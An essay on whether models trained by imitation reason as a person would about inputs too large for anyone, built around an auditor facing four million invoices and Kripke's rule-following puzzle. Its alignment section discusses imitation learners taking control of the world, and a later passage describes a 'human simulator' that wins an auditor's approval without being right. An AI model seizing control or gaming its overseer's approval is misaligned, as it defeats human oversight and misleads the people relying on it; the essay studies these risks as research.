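# Whether a Model Trained to Imitate People Can Reason as They Would About Inputs Too Large for Any Person

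## Imitation learning and the limits of human attention

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task by copying something that can already do it, usually a person. For example, a driver steers while a camera records the road, and the model learns to turn the wheel when the driver would have turned it. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopters and robots. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) include text generation among its uses. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word that a human writer chose.

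Imitation learning needs human demonstrations, and people can demonstrate only what they can do. But a model trained this way may receive an input far larger or more complex than anyone could take in, such as a company's whole accounts or the logs of a large computer network. No person has ever responded to such an input as a whole, so the model has no response to copy. How it will respond and how it should respond are separate open problems.

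### How a model learns to copy

The simplest version of the method is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lays out in four steps. Collect demonstrations from an expert; choose the form of the model; choose a loss, meaning a number that grows as the model's responses depart from the expert's; then adjust the model's parameters to bring the loss down. Each demonstration is a pair, an input x (what the person saw) and a response a (what the person did or said). The model gives a probability to every possible response, written π(a | x), and the usual loss over n pairs is

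L = −(1/n) × [log π(a₁ | x₁) + … + log π(aₙ | xₙ)]

A pair adds about 0.11 to the sum being averaged if the model gave the person's actual response a probability of 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Training therefore moves probability toward whatever the person did, right or wrong. With enough data from an auditor who always forgets the sales tax, training will produce a model that leaves it out too. The expert in Foster and colleagues' analysis need not be optimal, and the learner never receives a score for the task itself.

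There is a theorem behind the hope that this works. Suppose the expert follows some fixed rule, and the learner searches a finite set of N candidate rules that contains it. Then, as Foster and colleagues state the standard result, with probability at least 1 − δ the learned rule disagrees with the expert on a share of inputs no larger than roughly

log(N/δ) / n

With a million candidates, ten thousand demonstrations and δ at 1%, that comes to about 0.2%, constants aside. But this is a share of inputs from the same source as the demonstrations. If every demonstration used a file of four invoices, the theorem covers only files of four invoices, and a model could satisfy it while producing nonsense on every file of five. Which rule the model learns for longer files depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favor some rules over others that fit the training data equally well.

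Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the result as high error in situations that the training data represent poorly. Roboticists mostly worry about shift caused by the model's own actions. In an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp leaves a robot facing a scene that no demonstration contained, which can lead to further errors.

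Foster and colleagues found this problem smaller than theorists had thought. The older bound allowed the damage from errors to grow with the square of the number of steps in a task. They proved that the growth is only linear under the loss above if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the model applies one rule at every step. But the proof assumes full-length demonstrations of the task, so it does not help with tasks too long for anyone to demonstrate.

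The usual practical fix, an algorithm called DAgger, fails for the same reason. It runs the model, records the situations that arise, and has an expert say what to do in each. An expert can't do that when the input is four million invoices, because no person can read that many.

### Working memory and chunking

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one time, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan treated Miller's figure as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Drawing on a wide range of experiments, he argued that the limit is three to five chunks, about four on average.

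A chunk is a group of items that a person's knowledge has fused into one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four chunks for anyone who finds the groups meaningful. People recall around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. When experimenters stop people from silently repeating a list, the number recalled settles at about three chunks, and a well-learned pair of words counts the same as a single word, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*.

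Chunks can also contain smaller chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) describes paragraphs built from phrases, phrases from words, words from letters and letters from strokes. So if the material is familiar, a limit of four chunks does not put a fixed limit on how much information a person can handle.

There are two rival accounts of why the limit is so low. In one, the mind has a fixed number of slots, each of which holds one item sharply. In the other, it has a shared pool of resources, which it spreads thinner as items accumulate. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025), Soni and Frank of Brown University trace the limit to learning. They built a computer model of the prefrontal cortex, which holds items, and the basal ganglia, which learn through reward what to let in and what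 to read out. The model saw up to four coloured bars, one after another, and then had to reproduce the colour of one bar given only its orientation. Some versions of the model, but not others, could merge similar colours into a single slot, with some loss of precision.

Extra slots helped less than one would expect. A version with eight slots and no merging had twice the room it needed for four bars, but it guessed only slightly less often than a two-slot version that could merge, and it recalled colours precisely no more often. The problem was learning to manage the slots, because each reward reinforced all the earlier storing and retrieving decisions, whether or not they had been useful. The eight-slot version ended up reading from an average of 2.53 slots at once, compared with 1.08 for the two-slot versions.

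Soni and Frank call their account of human memory "somewhat speculative", and they point out a large difference between their model and people. The model learned the task from scratch, whereas people can do it after brief instructions. If their account is right, though, a person with a bigger memory would have had to learn how to use the extra capacity, and that learning might well have changed their habits of judgement too.

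An imitation learner does not inherit these limits just because people supplied its training data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments to predict human behaviour in general. When Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested the model's short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, Science (2025) reported. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes this to the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, which is not limited to anything like three or four items and whose contents do not fade.

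The same gap appears in ordinary language models. In earlier studies, models that predicted the next word more accurately also matched human reading times more closely, but from around 2022 this relation reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the reversal to larger training sets, stronger memory of that data, and near-perfect recall of earlier words in a context window that can hold millions of words.

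Bowers concluded that Centaur cannot be trusted to generalise beyond its training data, which a psychologist would consider a serious defect. Someone who wants a large file audited needs a memory that can hold 256 digits, but may worry about whether the model's judgements would still match a human auditor's.

### Four ways an input can be too much

A within-capacity input is small and simple enough for a person to judge directly, so somebody can collect a demonstration. No person could directly judge a beyond-capacity input. The most obvious cause is length. Ten million words at 250 words a minute take 40,000 minutes to read, or about 667 hours, nearly seventeen weeks of full-time work. Even if every page is easy, the reader will have forgotten most of the early pages by the time they reach the last ones.

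A short input can be too much for a person if its parts interact. Oh and Linzen discuss the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". It has only eleven words, all familiar, but readers often struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt. They have to hold three subjects in mind and match them to three verbs in reverse order. Reading faster would not help, though writing down the matches might. The number of relations also grows faster than the number of parts. Four items make six pairs, and a hundred items make 4,950.

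Unfamiliar concepts create a different difficulty, because chunking relies on what a person already knows. Someone who has never heard of James Bond or the American emergency number has to remember 911 007 as six separate digits. Similarly, an auditor cannot judge an invoice for a financial instrument they have never encountered, even if the invoice is short and simple.

A person could handle some inputs only after weeks or months of learning. The Marginalian (2012) describes a volunteer in a memory experiment, a keen runner, who got bored and began to hear groups of digits as running times. About 20 months later, he could repeat a sequence of 80 digits. We can't sensibly ask what he could recall without specifying a date, and the same is true of asking what a person would conclude from evidence that takes months to absorb.

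### The auditor and the four million invoices

Suppose an auditor can compare four invoices at a time, and an imitation learner has trained on the auditor's answers about files of four. Someone then gives the learner a file of 4,194,304 (4^11) invoices and asks three questions: What is the total? Is any invoice fraudulent? Do any two invoices share a number?

The total is hard to compute only because the input is so long. Each invoice contributes to it independently of the others. At four invoices a minute, the auditor would need about 17,500 hours, or between eight and nine working years. That would be an absurd plan, but the auditor could understand every step.

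Detecting a shared number requires comparing two invoices, which may be anywhere in the file. The file contains about 8.8 trillion pairs of invoices. Reading it once in separate groups of four puts about 6.3 million of those pairs side by side, or one in 1.4 million, so the auditor could look at every invoice and still miss nearly every duplicate.

Fraud can involve all four kinds of excess. Some false invoices look wrong on their own, while others look wrong only when compared with other invoices, as when a supplier's bills always fall just below the amount that needs a manager's signature. The scheme may depend on a tax rule the auditor does not know, or be noticeable only to someone who has spent a month learning what is normal for the company.

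An ordinary computer program could find the total and the shared numbers in moments. They are useful in the example because their correct answers are known, so anyone can check whether a method for extending the auditor's judgement reaches them. Whether there is fraud is the question that calls for an auditor's judgement, and it has no known answer to check against.

### Why alignment researchers care

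Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, are interested in large inputs partly because people become unable to demonstrate tasks at about the point where AI systems would be most useful. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) lists three sources of training signal: a program that scores the result, a person who performs the task, and a person who judges the machine's attempt. None of these is available for designing a transit system or managing every detail of a large network's security, though a person can still tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The proposed remedy, amplification, lets a person answer a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of a model trained on easier ones.

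A more contested reason is the belief that human-like reasoning is safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and they reason that an advanced imitation learner is unlikely to do this because it will probably imitate well. They contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to maximise a reward and to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

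Large inputs make it harder to support the premise that the learner imitates well, because that support comes from contexts in which a human acted, and no human has acted on the full file of invoices. The argument still gives some reason to think the model would not be dangerous, since we can be sure that an auditor would not seize control of the world to finish the file, even if we don't know what the auditor would conclude about it. The argument offers much less assurance against ordinary errors, such as being wrong about the fraud.

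Cohen and Hutter also address an objection from the AI researcher David Krueger. "Do this optimally" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule wherever the human's actions happened to be optimal. For example, if the auditor always adds up four invoices correctly, the data fit "the correct total" and "what the auditor would say" equally well. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to account for all its data, and that a rule which is human in most contexts and optimal in a few is cumbersome. They add that no human has ever acted optimally in the dangerous sense, which involves taking over the world to be certain of success. Their answer seems right about takeover but is less convincing about addition, where it would hardly matter if the learner adopted the optimal rule.

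Another argument holds that what people value depends on how they think about it, so a machine that thinks differently may lose human values. Its proponents offer this as a plausible postulate and concede that the theory of what "humanlike reasoning" is has barely begun. Critics reply that humans are not aligned by default, since psychopaths have human cognition and ordinary people behave well partly because of the society around them. They see copying human thought as another way to supply capability, which someone must still direct toward a goal. They think its only advantage is that people understand this kind of mind a little better than the alternatives.

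Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, doubts that human-likeness is either necessary or enough. In a talk in December 2025, he compared AI systems to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but still cope decently with many unfamiliar pictures. He asks instead whether a system will fail catastrophically on the inputs that matter. He also thinks that new inputs to an unchanged system are a considerably safer test than a jump in the system's abilities. The auditor's file is the safer case, since only the file grows and the model stays the same. But his optimism rests on experiments in which researchers train a system one way, try it on something new, and see what happens. Such an experiment can check the model's answers about the total and the shared numbers, but to check its answer about the fraud, somebody first has to decide what the right answer would have been.

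## What "as the person would reason" can mean when no person could do it

To check whether a model judged the four million invoices as the auditor would have, we need a target judgement, the answer that counts as what the auditor would conclude. "As the auditor would reason" has at least five readings. For a file of four invoices, they nearly always give the same answer, so people collecting demonstrations don't have to choose between them. For the large file, the readings give different answers, and some may give none.

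### Five readings of the phrase

The most literal reading is the overload response, which is whatever the auditor does when the file arrives. Most auditors would refuse, ask for a computer, or look at a few pages and guess. This reading describes something that could actually happen, and it fits the usual training loss. It doesn't help anyone who wanted an audit much, though "I can't tell from this" is sometimes the right answer.

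The patient auditor is the same person with the same small working memory, but with as much time and paper as the job needs. How long the job takes depends heavily on the method. An auditor who looked for shared invoice numbers by comparing every pair side by side, at four invoices a minute, would need more than 35 million years of full-time work. An auditor who copied the numbers onto cards and sorted them would need up to 92 million comparisons, or about 75 years at ten a minute. "Unlimited time and notes" describes both of these people, and also the one who never thinks of sorting. Such a long job would also change the auditor. After eight or nine years of reading invoices just to find the total, the auditor would know far better what is normal for the company, and might have become stricter or bored.

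The enlarged auditor is the same person as the real auditor, except that their memory can hold all 4,194,304 invoices at once, the way the real auditor's holds four. They could make at a glance comparisons that take the patient auditor decades. This reading is attractive because it seems to remove the memory limit without changing the auditor's judgement.

The extended rule is whatever rule the auditor follows with four invoices, applied to more of them. No person has to apply it, because a machine could. "As the auditor would reason" then means something closer to "by the auditor's standards".

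Finally, the endorsed verdict is the answer that the auditor would accept after reviewing it and the reasons for it, even if they could never have found it themselves. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If the auditor were shown that invoice 12 and invoice 3,900,000 have the same number printed on them, they would agree within seconds that the file contains a duplicate. But no pair of invoices could show that the file has no duplicates, so the auditor would have to trust the procedure that produced that verdict.

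### One file, several answers

Suppose the auditor who always forgets the sales tax also watches for bills just below $10,000, the level at which a manager has to sign. The auditor flags a supplier that sent two or more such bills among the four invoices, but lets a single one pass. The large file has one repeated invoice number, on two invoices millions of places apart. It also has sixty bills of about $9,900 from one supplier, scattered so that no four neighbouring invoices include two of them.

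| Reading | What is the total? | Do two invoices share a number? | Is the supplier suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload response | A refusal or a guess | A refusal, or "none that I saw" | A refusal, or "nothing odd" |
| Patient auditor | A total without the tax, plus any slips | Yes, if the notes are in order of number | Probably yes, if the notes are in order of supplier |
| Enlarged auditor | Unclear whether they would notice the missing tax | Yes, if the extra memory works as hoped | Unclear, since their standards may shift |
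| Extended rule | Depends on whether leaving out the tax is part of the rule | Yes | Yes by one rule, no by another |
| Endorsed verdict | The correct total, once someone points out the tax | Yes, on seeing the pair | Depends on the evidence in the review |

The auditor's habit fits two rules, which give different answers about the supplier when extended to the larger file. One rule is to flag any supplier with at least two invoices just below the limit. The other is to flag a supplier when such invoices make up at least half of the file. The two rules agree on every possible file of four invoices. In a file of 4,194,304, the supplier's sixty invoices just below the limit are enough to flag it under the first rule but not under the second, which requires at least 2,097,152.

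Neither rule is a sensible way to audit a company. The first would flag many honest suppliers, since anyone who sends thousands of bills will probably send two for just under $10,000. The second would flag almost nobody. A good auditor would presumably use a third rule, such as comparing the number of these bills with the number expected from that supplier. But the demonstrations don't show this third rule, and the auditor may never have thought about the question.

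### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, argued that the same kind of doubt arises even about addition. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops some remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein, Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "+" the person has always meant a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

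x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, the answer faithful to the person's past usage is 5. Kripke agrees that this suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and every sum they have ever done fits both functions. Better recall would not help, because the sceptic already grants that the person remembers everything perfectly and makes no arithmetic mistakes, and questions whether there was anything definite to remember. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, picks out the passage where Kripke observes that people give themselves only a finite number of examples of a function.

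The sceptic can challenge any explanation the person gives of what they meant. If the person says that adding two numbers means counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic can reply that by "count" they meant "quount", which matches counting for small heaps but gives different results for large ones. Any further explanation will use words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Arithmetic makes the problem vivid, but Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that it applies to all linguistic expressions, so it also applies to an auditor's use of "suspicious".

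A more promising reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what a person would do if asked. Had someone asked for 68 + 57 yesterday, the person would have said 125, which rules out quus as defined above. Kripke responds by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for the person to add, and gives 5 beyond that. Some numbers are so long that the person would die before the questioner finished reading them out. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls these inaccessible numbers. The person has no disposition to give their sum, so the person's dispositions fit plus and the new quus equally well. Philosophers call this the finitude problem.

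Kripke's adder reaches the limit of what a person can do only at numbers nobody will ever need, but an auditor who must compare invoices in a single view, without notes, reaches it at the fifth invoice.

### The bigger brain

Kripke rejected the obvious reply that the limit is an accident of biology, and that a person with a big enough brain and a long enough life would go on adding. This reply is the same idea as the enlarged auditor. Kripke thought nobody was in a position to say it, because we have no idea what would happen to someone whose brain had been stuffed with extra matter. He called the outcome "obviously indeterminate", since the person might go insane or start to answer by a rule like quus.

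One could instead describe the enlargement as giving the person the means to carry out their intentions toward very large numbers. They would then certainly give the sum if they intended addition. But describing it this way assumes an answer to the original question, which was whether they intended addition or quaddition.

We have the same two options for specifying the enlarged auditor. The first is to imagine a person with more memory and everything else the same, but that does not describe any particular change to a brain. Soni and Frank's eight-slot model developed different habits from the two-slot versions, which is weak evidence about people but shows that adding capacity can also change habits. The second is to stipulate that the enlarged auditor goes on applying the same standards. The auditor will then conclude whatever the extended rule implies, and imagining more memory adds nothing,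 because we need to know the rule before we can say what the auditor would conclude.

Kripke's sceptic argued for a much broader conclusion, that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Kripke found that conclusion intolerable. He replied, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we may say someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's in enough cases. This helps little with the large file, because the community of auditors has never judged a file that size by eye either. But one can reject the sceptic's conclusion about meaning and still accept that nobody knows what an enlarged person would say.

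### Replies from idealisation

Scientists often rely on laws about conditions that never hold exactly. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with using this point against Kripke. We don't know everything that would be true if a gas met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, but we do know that its volume would vary inversely with its pressure. In the same way, we might know that an enlarged person would go on adding even if we knew nothing else about them.

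Fodor is right that an idealisation doesn't require complete knowledge. But physicists have good evidence for theirs, because real gases follow the ideal gas law more closely as their pressure falls, and physicists can explain why. Nobody has a similar series of people with larger and larger working memories. The runner who learned to repeat 80 digits is not an example, because he grouped the digits into familiar running times.

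Simon Blackburn questions whether a person's dispositions are finite in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984). He points out that a fragile glass could break in infinitely many places. We can say that it would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before it got there. Likewise, a person who will never reach the end of an enormous sum may still have dispositions that settle which answer they would accept. It is the answer they would get by repeating, enough times, procedures they are already disposed to use.

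This is convincing as a practical matter for the total of the invoices, because adding the four-millionth invoice to a running total takes the same steps as adding the fifth. Blackburn's proposal also requires only more repetitions, not a larger brain, so it supports the patient auditor and the extended rule better than it supports the enlarged auditor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives two objections. The first is that using a procedure is already following a rule, so the sceptic can ask which procedure the person was using. The second is that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri as it is now, whereas a person would need to be a very different kind of creature to handle inaccessible numbers, perhaps one with a brain the size of the universe. Someone with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say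 that this gives the rest of us the potential to be world champion.

Boghossian became stricter about such idealisations over time. In 1989 he wrote that only some of them are legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this does not give it the ability to do so. Nobody had a general account of which idealisations to allow, and Boghossian left it to Kripke to show that imagining a bigger brain was illegitimate.

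By 2015 Boghossian had his own reason to exclude the bigger brain, which was that changing a person's powers is different from changing their circumstances. We can ask what someone would say when sober and well rested in a quiet room, because that question is about the powers they have. If we make them much more powerful, we are no longer asking about them. A Volkswagen Golf cannot overtake a Bentley at full speed, and it would be absurd to say it can because it could with a Ferrari's power. Boghossian also corrects Kripke, arguing that our ignorance about the bigger brain shows only that nobody is yet entitled to say it would go on adding, not that it would not.

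If Boghossian is right, the enlarged auditor's conclusion is not evidence of what the actual auditor thinks, even if somebody could discover it. The patient auditor's conclusion is better evidence, since a desk and a stack of paper are part of the auditor's circumstances. It is less clear whether the extra time is too, because eight years of adding up fits within a career but 75 years of sorting cards does not, and Boghossian treats a limited lifespan as one of a person's own limits.

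Someone who only wants the fraud found might not mind this objection, because the model could be good at finding fraud whether or not we call its reasoning the auditor's. The objection matters to people who trust the answer because it is the auditor's, since they would be trusting a reasoner nobody has any experience with.

### Competence and performance

The extended rule avoids speculation about enlarged people if a rule can be separated from the limits on applying it. The best-known case for such a separation comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, how they use it in real situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue affect performance, but a grammar, in Chomsky's view, describes competence.

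Take the sentence about the rat from the previous section. English allows a speaker to attach a clause to a noun, and that clause can contain another noun with a clause of its own:

- The rat ate the malt.
- The rat the cat loved ate the malt.
- The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt.

The rule can be applied any number of times. Most readers understand the second sentence and get lost in the third, but with a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. They can also compare it with a version that puts the same relations in an easier order, "The dog chased the cat that loved the rat that ate the malt". Readers who couldn't understand the nested version can then see that it was grammatical and what it meant.

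In 1999, the psycholinguists Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported that readers rated certain deeply nested sentences about as acceptable with the middle verb missing as with all three verbs. A model that copied these ratings would learn to accept the ungrammatical versions. Given time and a pencil, readers can find the missing verb, so their careful judgment here agrees with the rules of grammar extended to this depth, rather than with their quick response.

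C. B. Martin and John Heil defended a similar view of addition in 1998. In their account, as Boghossian explains it, a person who has mastered addition is ready to add numbers of any size but lacks the separate capacity to take in very large ones. Boghossian compares the idea to a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a tape for storage, a head that reads and writes on it, and a table of instructions. A longer tape lets the machine handle longer inputs without changing the table. If the auditor's brain worked like this, "the same rule with more invoices" would have a definite meaning, and we could ignore what extra memory does to people.

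Boghossian replies that whatever part of the brain holds the table will also wear out, so the sceptic can ask which table it holds. He borrows Edward Stabler's example of a wire that carries electrical pulses, so that if three go in, three come out. Suppose the wire fails after the 57th pulse. We would normally say that it was computing the function that returns whatever number it receives, and then broke. But we could also say that it worked perfectly, and was computing a function that returns each number up to 57 and zero after that. Stabler answers that we have to look at the wire's normal operating conditions. Boghossian says that the designer's intentions help settle what is normal for a device. But people have no designer, and evolution is unlikely to have favoured one way of handling numbers that no human could reach.

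David Lewis, another American philosopher, proposed a simpler way to dismiss quus. He argued that addition is the more natural thing to mean, because adding large numbers, unlike quadding them, is going on in the same way as before. Boghossian objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and properties of objects, such as being green. Lewis's reply is still close to the reason most people would give for ignoring quus, that it has an arbitrary exception built into it.

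It doesn't help us choose between the auditor's two rules about suppliers, "at least two" and "at least half", because both are simple and neither contains an exception. Someone who followed either rule from four invoices to four million could fairly claim to be going on in the same way.

### Does an auditor's judgement have a grammar?

Even in linguistics, not everyone accepts that grammatical rules and memory limits are separate. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 1999 that neural networks trained on nested sentences do worse as the nesting deepens, much as people do. The difficulty was part of the skill the networks learned, rather than the effect of a small memory on a rule for unlimited nesting. Still, linguists have considerable evidence for the separation. Speakers of a language largely agree about which sentences are grammatical, and working through a sentence slowly with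 a pencil usually confirms the rule.

Boghossian finds the separation appealing for addition and other mathematical notions, but doubts that it works for every concept. He asks what the two components would be for the concept of water, or for the concept expressed by "ought". An auditor's concept of a suspicious bill seems closer to these than to addition. An auditor who finds a bill suspicious draws on memories of past frauds and a sense of how bad it would be to accuse an honest supplier. It is hard to say which part of this is the rule and which part supplies its inputs.

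The auditor's habit may even depend on seeing only a few invoices at a time. Two bills just below $10,000 are striking among four invoices because the auditor can't know how common such bills are in the rest of the file. Flagging a supplier with two of them is then a reasonable rule of thumb. Someone who could see the whole file wouldn't need the rule, so extending it to four million invoices may mean keeping a habit after the reason for it is gone.

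Other parts of the job extend easily to a file of any size. The rule carries over when the standard for an item, or for a pair of items, does not depend on the rest of the file. For example, adding more invoices does not change whether two invoice numbers match or whether an invoice is signed. The standard for "unusual" does depend on the rest of the file, as do the standards for "excessive" and most other words an auditor would use about fraud.

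Kripke raised a version of the sales tax problem, known as the error problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who forgets to carry and so gives 28 as the sum of 19 and 19. We want to say that this person means addition and gets it wrong, but if their rule is whatever they do, they are correctly following an odd rule of their own. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we look at what people do in the great majority of normal situations, when they are clear-headed and nothing is interfering with their thinking. This handles occasional slips but not the sales tax, which the auditor forgets every time, however clear-headed.

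The auditor's response to correction would show whether they meant to include the tax. If someone points out the omission and the auditor says "of course, I should have added that", then the total without tax was wrong by the auditor's own standards. Kripke insisted on this distinction between what a person will answer and what they should answer, given what they mean. The endorsed verdict also relies on an auditor's considered response to correction.

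### Can someone who has seen everything still speak for the auditor?

Philosophers have examined a very similar idea in debates about well-being. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's influential 1986 version, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. On this view, people can be wrong about their own good, even though each person's own point of view determines what it is.

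In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that no single person could have all the information. To compare possible lives, the informed adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But an adviser who has already lived other lives cannot know at first hand what it is like to be, say, an Amish person who has no idea what the rest of society offers. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, each will affect how the next is experienced, and the order may affect the verdict. Perhaps the adviser could forget each life before starting another and remember them all together at the end, but it is far from clear that someone in that state could weigh them sensibly. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

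In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned why the opinion of a fully informed version of you should have authority. How well someone appreciates a fact depends on their temperament, their interests and what they have learned to notice. To appreciate all the facts, a person would need traits they lack, and some of those traits may be impossible to combine. The result may be someone who began as you, but whose opinion about your life you have no special reason to accept.

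An auditor who had absorbed all four million invoices and every record behind them might come to regard small tricks as normal business, or begin to see fraud everywhere. Their standards might also depend on whether they started with the honest suppliers or the crooked ones. The original auditor could reasonably refuse to accept either set of standards as their own.

These objections are weaker for auditing than for well-being, because many auditing questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's point of view. If the fully informed auditor says that a delivery never arrived, we should believe them even if reading all the invoices has changed their character, because they have checked and the original auditor would want to know. The objections are stronger when the question is whether a pattern is suspicious enough to justify an accusation, since that depends on how the auditor weighs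 a missed fraud against an unfair accusation. Deciding whether there is fraud usually involves both kinds of question.

To preserve the auditor's character, one could give the original auditor only an hour and a single page of evidence. But whoever chooses the page can often determine the verdict. If it lists the sixty bills for $9,900, the auditor will probably conclude that the supplier is avoiding the need for the manager's signature. If it also includes a price list on which the supplier's only machine costs $9,900, the auditor will probably let the matter drop. A human simulator, a model that reports what a person would believe after seeing the evidence, could therefore win approval every time without being right.

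Counting only a verdict that the auditor would keep however much more evidence they saw would bring back the problems that Sobel and Rosati raised, because we would have to know what the auditor would think after seeing everything. In practice, someone has to choose how long the review lasts and who can add to the file, and the endorsed verdict will partly reflect those choices.

### Which readings an experiment can check

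The overload response is the easiest to check. Researchers can hand people files that are too large for them and record what they do.

Researchers can check the patient auditor on files up to a certain size. At four invoices a minute, reading 256 invoices once takes about an hour, 4,096 take 17 hours, and 65,536 take nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The full file takes more than eight years, so the result would also reflect how those years of work had affected the auditor. Researchers can still use the smaller files to test whether an auditor with notes gives the same kind of answer at 4,096 invoices as at four.

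Researchers can use the same files to test rival versions of the extended rule. If the auditor gets sixteen invoices, two of them from one supplier and just below $10,000, the rule "at least two" flags the supplier and the rule "at least half" does not. An auditor who hesitates, or asks how many bills the supplier usually sends, may be using neither rule. Each such test eliminates the rules that disagree with the auditor at that size, but none can eliminate every rule that differs from the auditor's only at some larger size. This is a practical form of Kripke's finitude problem. Researchers can still check a model's answers about the total and the shared numbers on the whole file, but they can't check its judgments of suspicion until somebody says what the rule is.

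Once someone has specified the review, researchers could test an endorsed verdict by showing it to several auditors with different selections of evidence, or with the same evidence in a different order, and seeing whether they agree. Wide disagreement would show that endorsement depended heavily on how the evidence was selected or ordered. Agreement would be reassuring about that kind of review, but it would not show what the auditors would think if they knew everything.

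We can't run an experiment to find out how the auditor would reason with an enlarged memory. Even if engineers one day found a way to add the memory, they would learn only how that method changed that auditor, and a different method might produce an auditor who disagreed.

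## Whether training on small cases settles behaviour on large ones

Nobody can watch the auditor take in four million invoices at once, but anyone can watch them judge four, as many times as they like. An optimist might say that this is enough, for three reasons:

1. The model gives the auditor's answers on files of four.
2. The simplest way to give those answers is to follow the auditor's own procedure, and training finds the simplest way.
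3. A procedure works on a file of any size.

If all three premises hold, the model will judge the large file as the auditor would, at least in the sense of the extended rule. Similarly, a child who has learned to carry digits in three-digit sums can usually add seven-digit numbers, and few teachers worry that the child has learned something else. But any of the premises can fail while the others hold.

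### The fifth invoice

Suppose the auditor reports the totals of files containing one to four invoices and, for once, makes no mistakes. A very simple model multiplies the amount in each position by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Training on enough varied files brings the first four weights to 1. But the fifth position is empty in every training file, and an empty position counts as zero, so w₅x₅ is zero whatever w₅ is. The loss therefore doesn't depend on w₅, and training never changes w₅.

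The trained model then gets a file of five invoices, for $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500. If the engineer started every weight at zero, w₅ is still zero, so the model adds up only the first four invoices and outputs $1,000. If w₅ started at a random value of 0.3, the model outputs $1,150. If the engineer made all the positions share a single weight, that weight is now 1 and the model outputs the correct total, $1,500. These models give the same total for every file of up to four invoices, so no number of such files could distinguish them.

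Bayes' rule gives the same result for any two rules A and B:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

If both rules predict the demonstrations equally well, the last fraction is 1, and the odds after training equal the odds before it. Those starting odds are the learner's inductive bias. In the example, the engineer set them by choosing the weights' starting values and whether the positions shared a weight.

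We can't tell from the demonstrations which kind of auditor we have, so we can't tell whether sharing a weight is right. It seems obviously right because we know that a total doesn't depend on the order of the invoices, but it would be wrong for an auditor who only reads the first four pages of any document.

Some procedures for checking four invoices don't specify what to do with a fifth. "Spread them out and see if anything looks odd" could be extended to "look at them in separate groups of four" or "look at every possible group of four". For the large file, the first takes 1,048,576 looks and the second about 1.3 × 10²⁵.

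### Is the auditor's procedure the simplest?

The optimist also needs the auditor's procedure to be simpler than its rivals. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has given a reason to doubt this for the most faithful procedure of all, a copy of the person's brain. She supposes that an imitator works roughly like a Bayesian reasoner that gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about

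2^(−number of bits in its shortest description)

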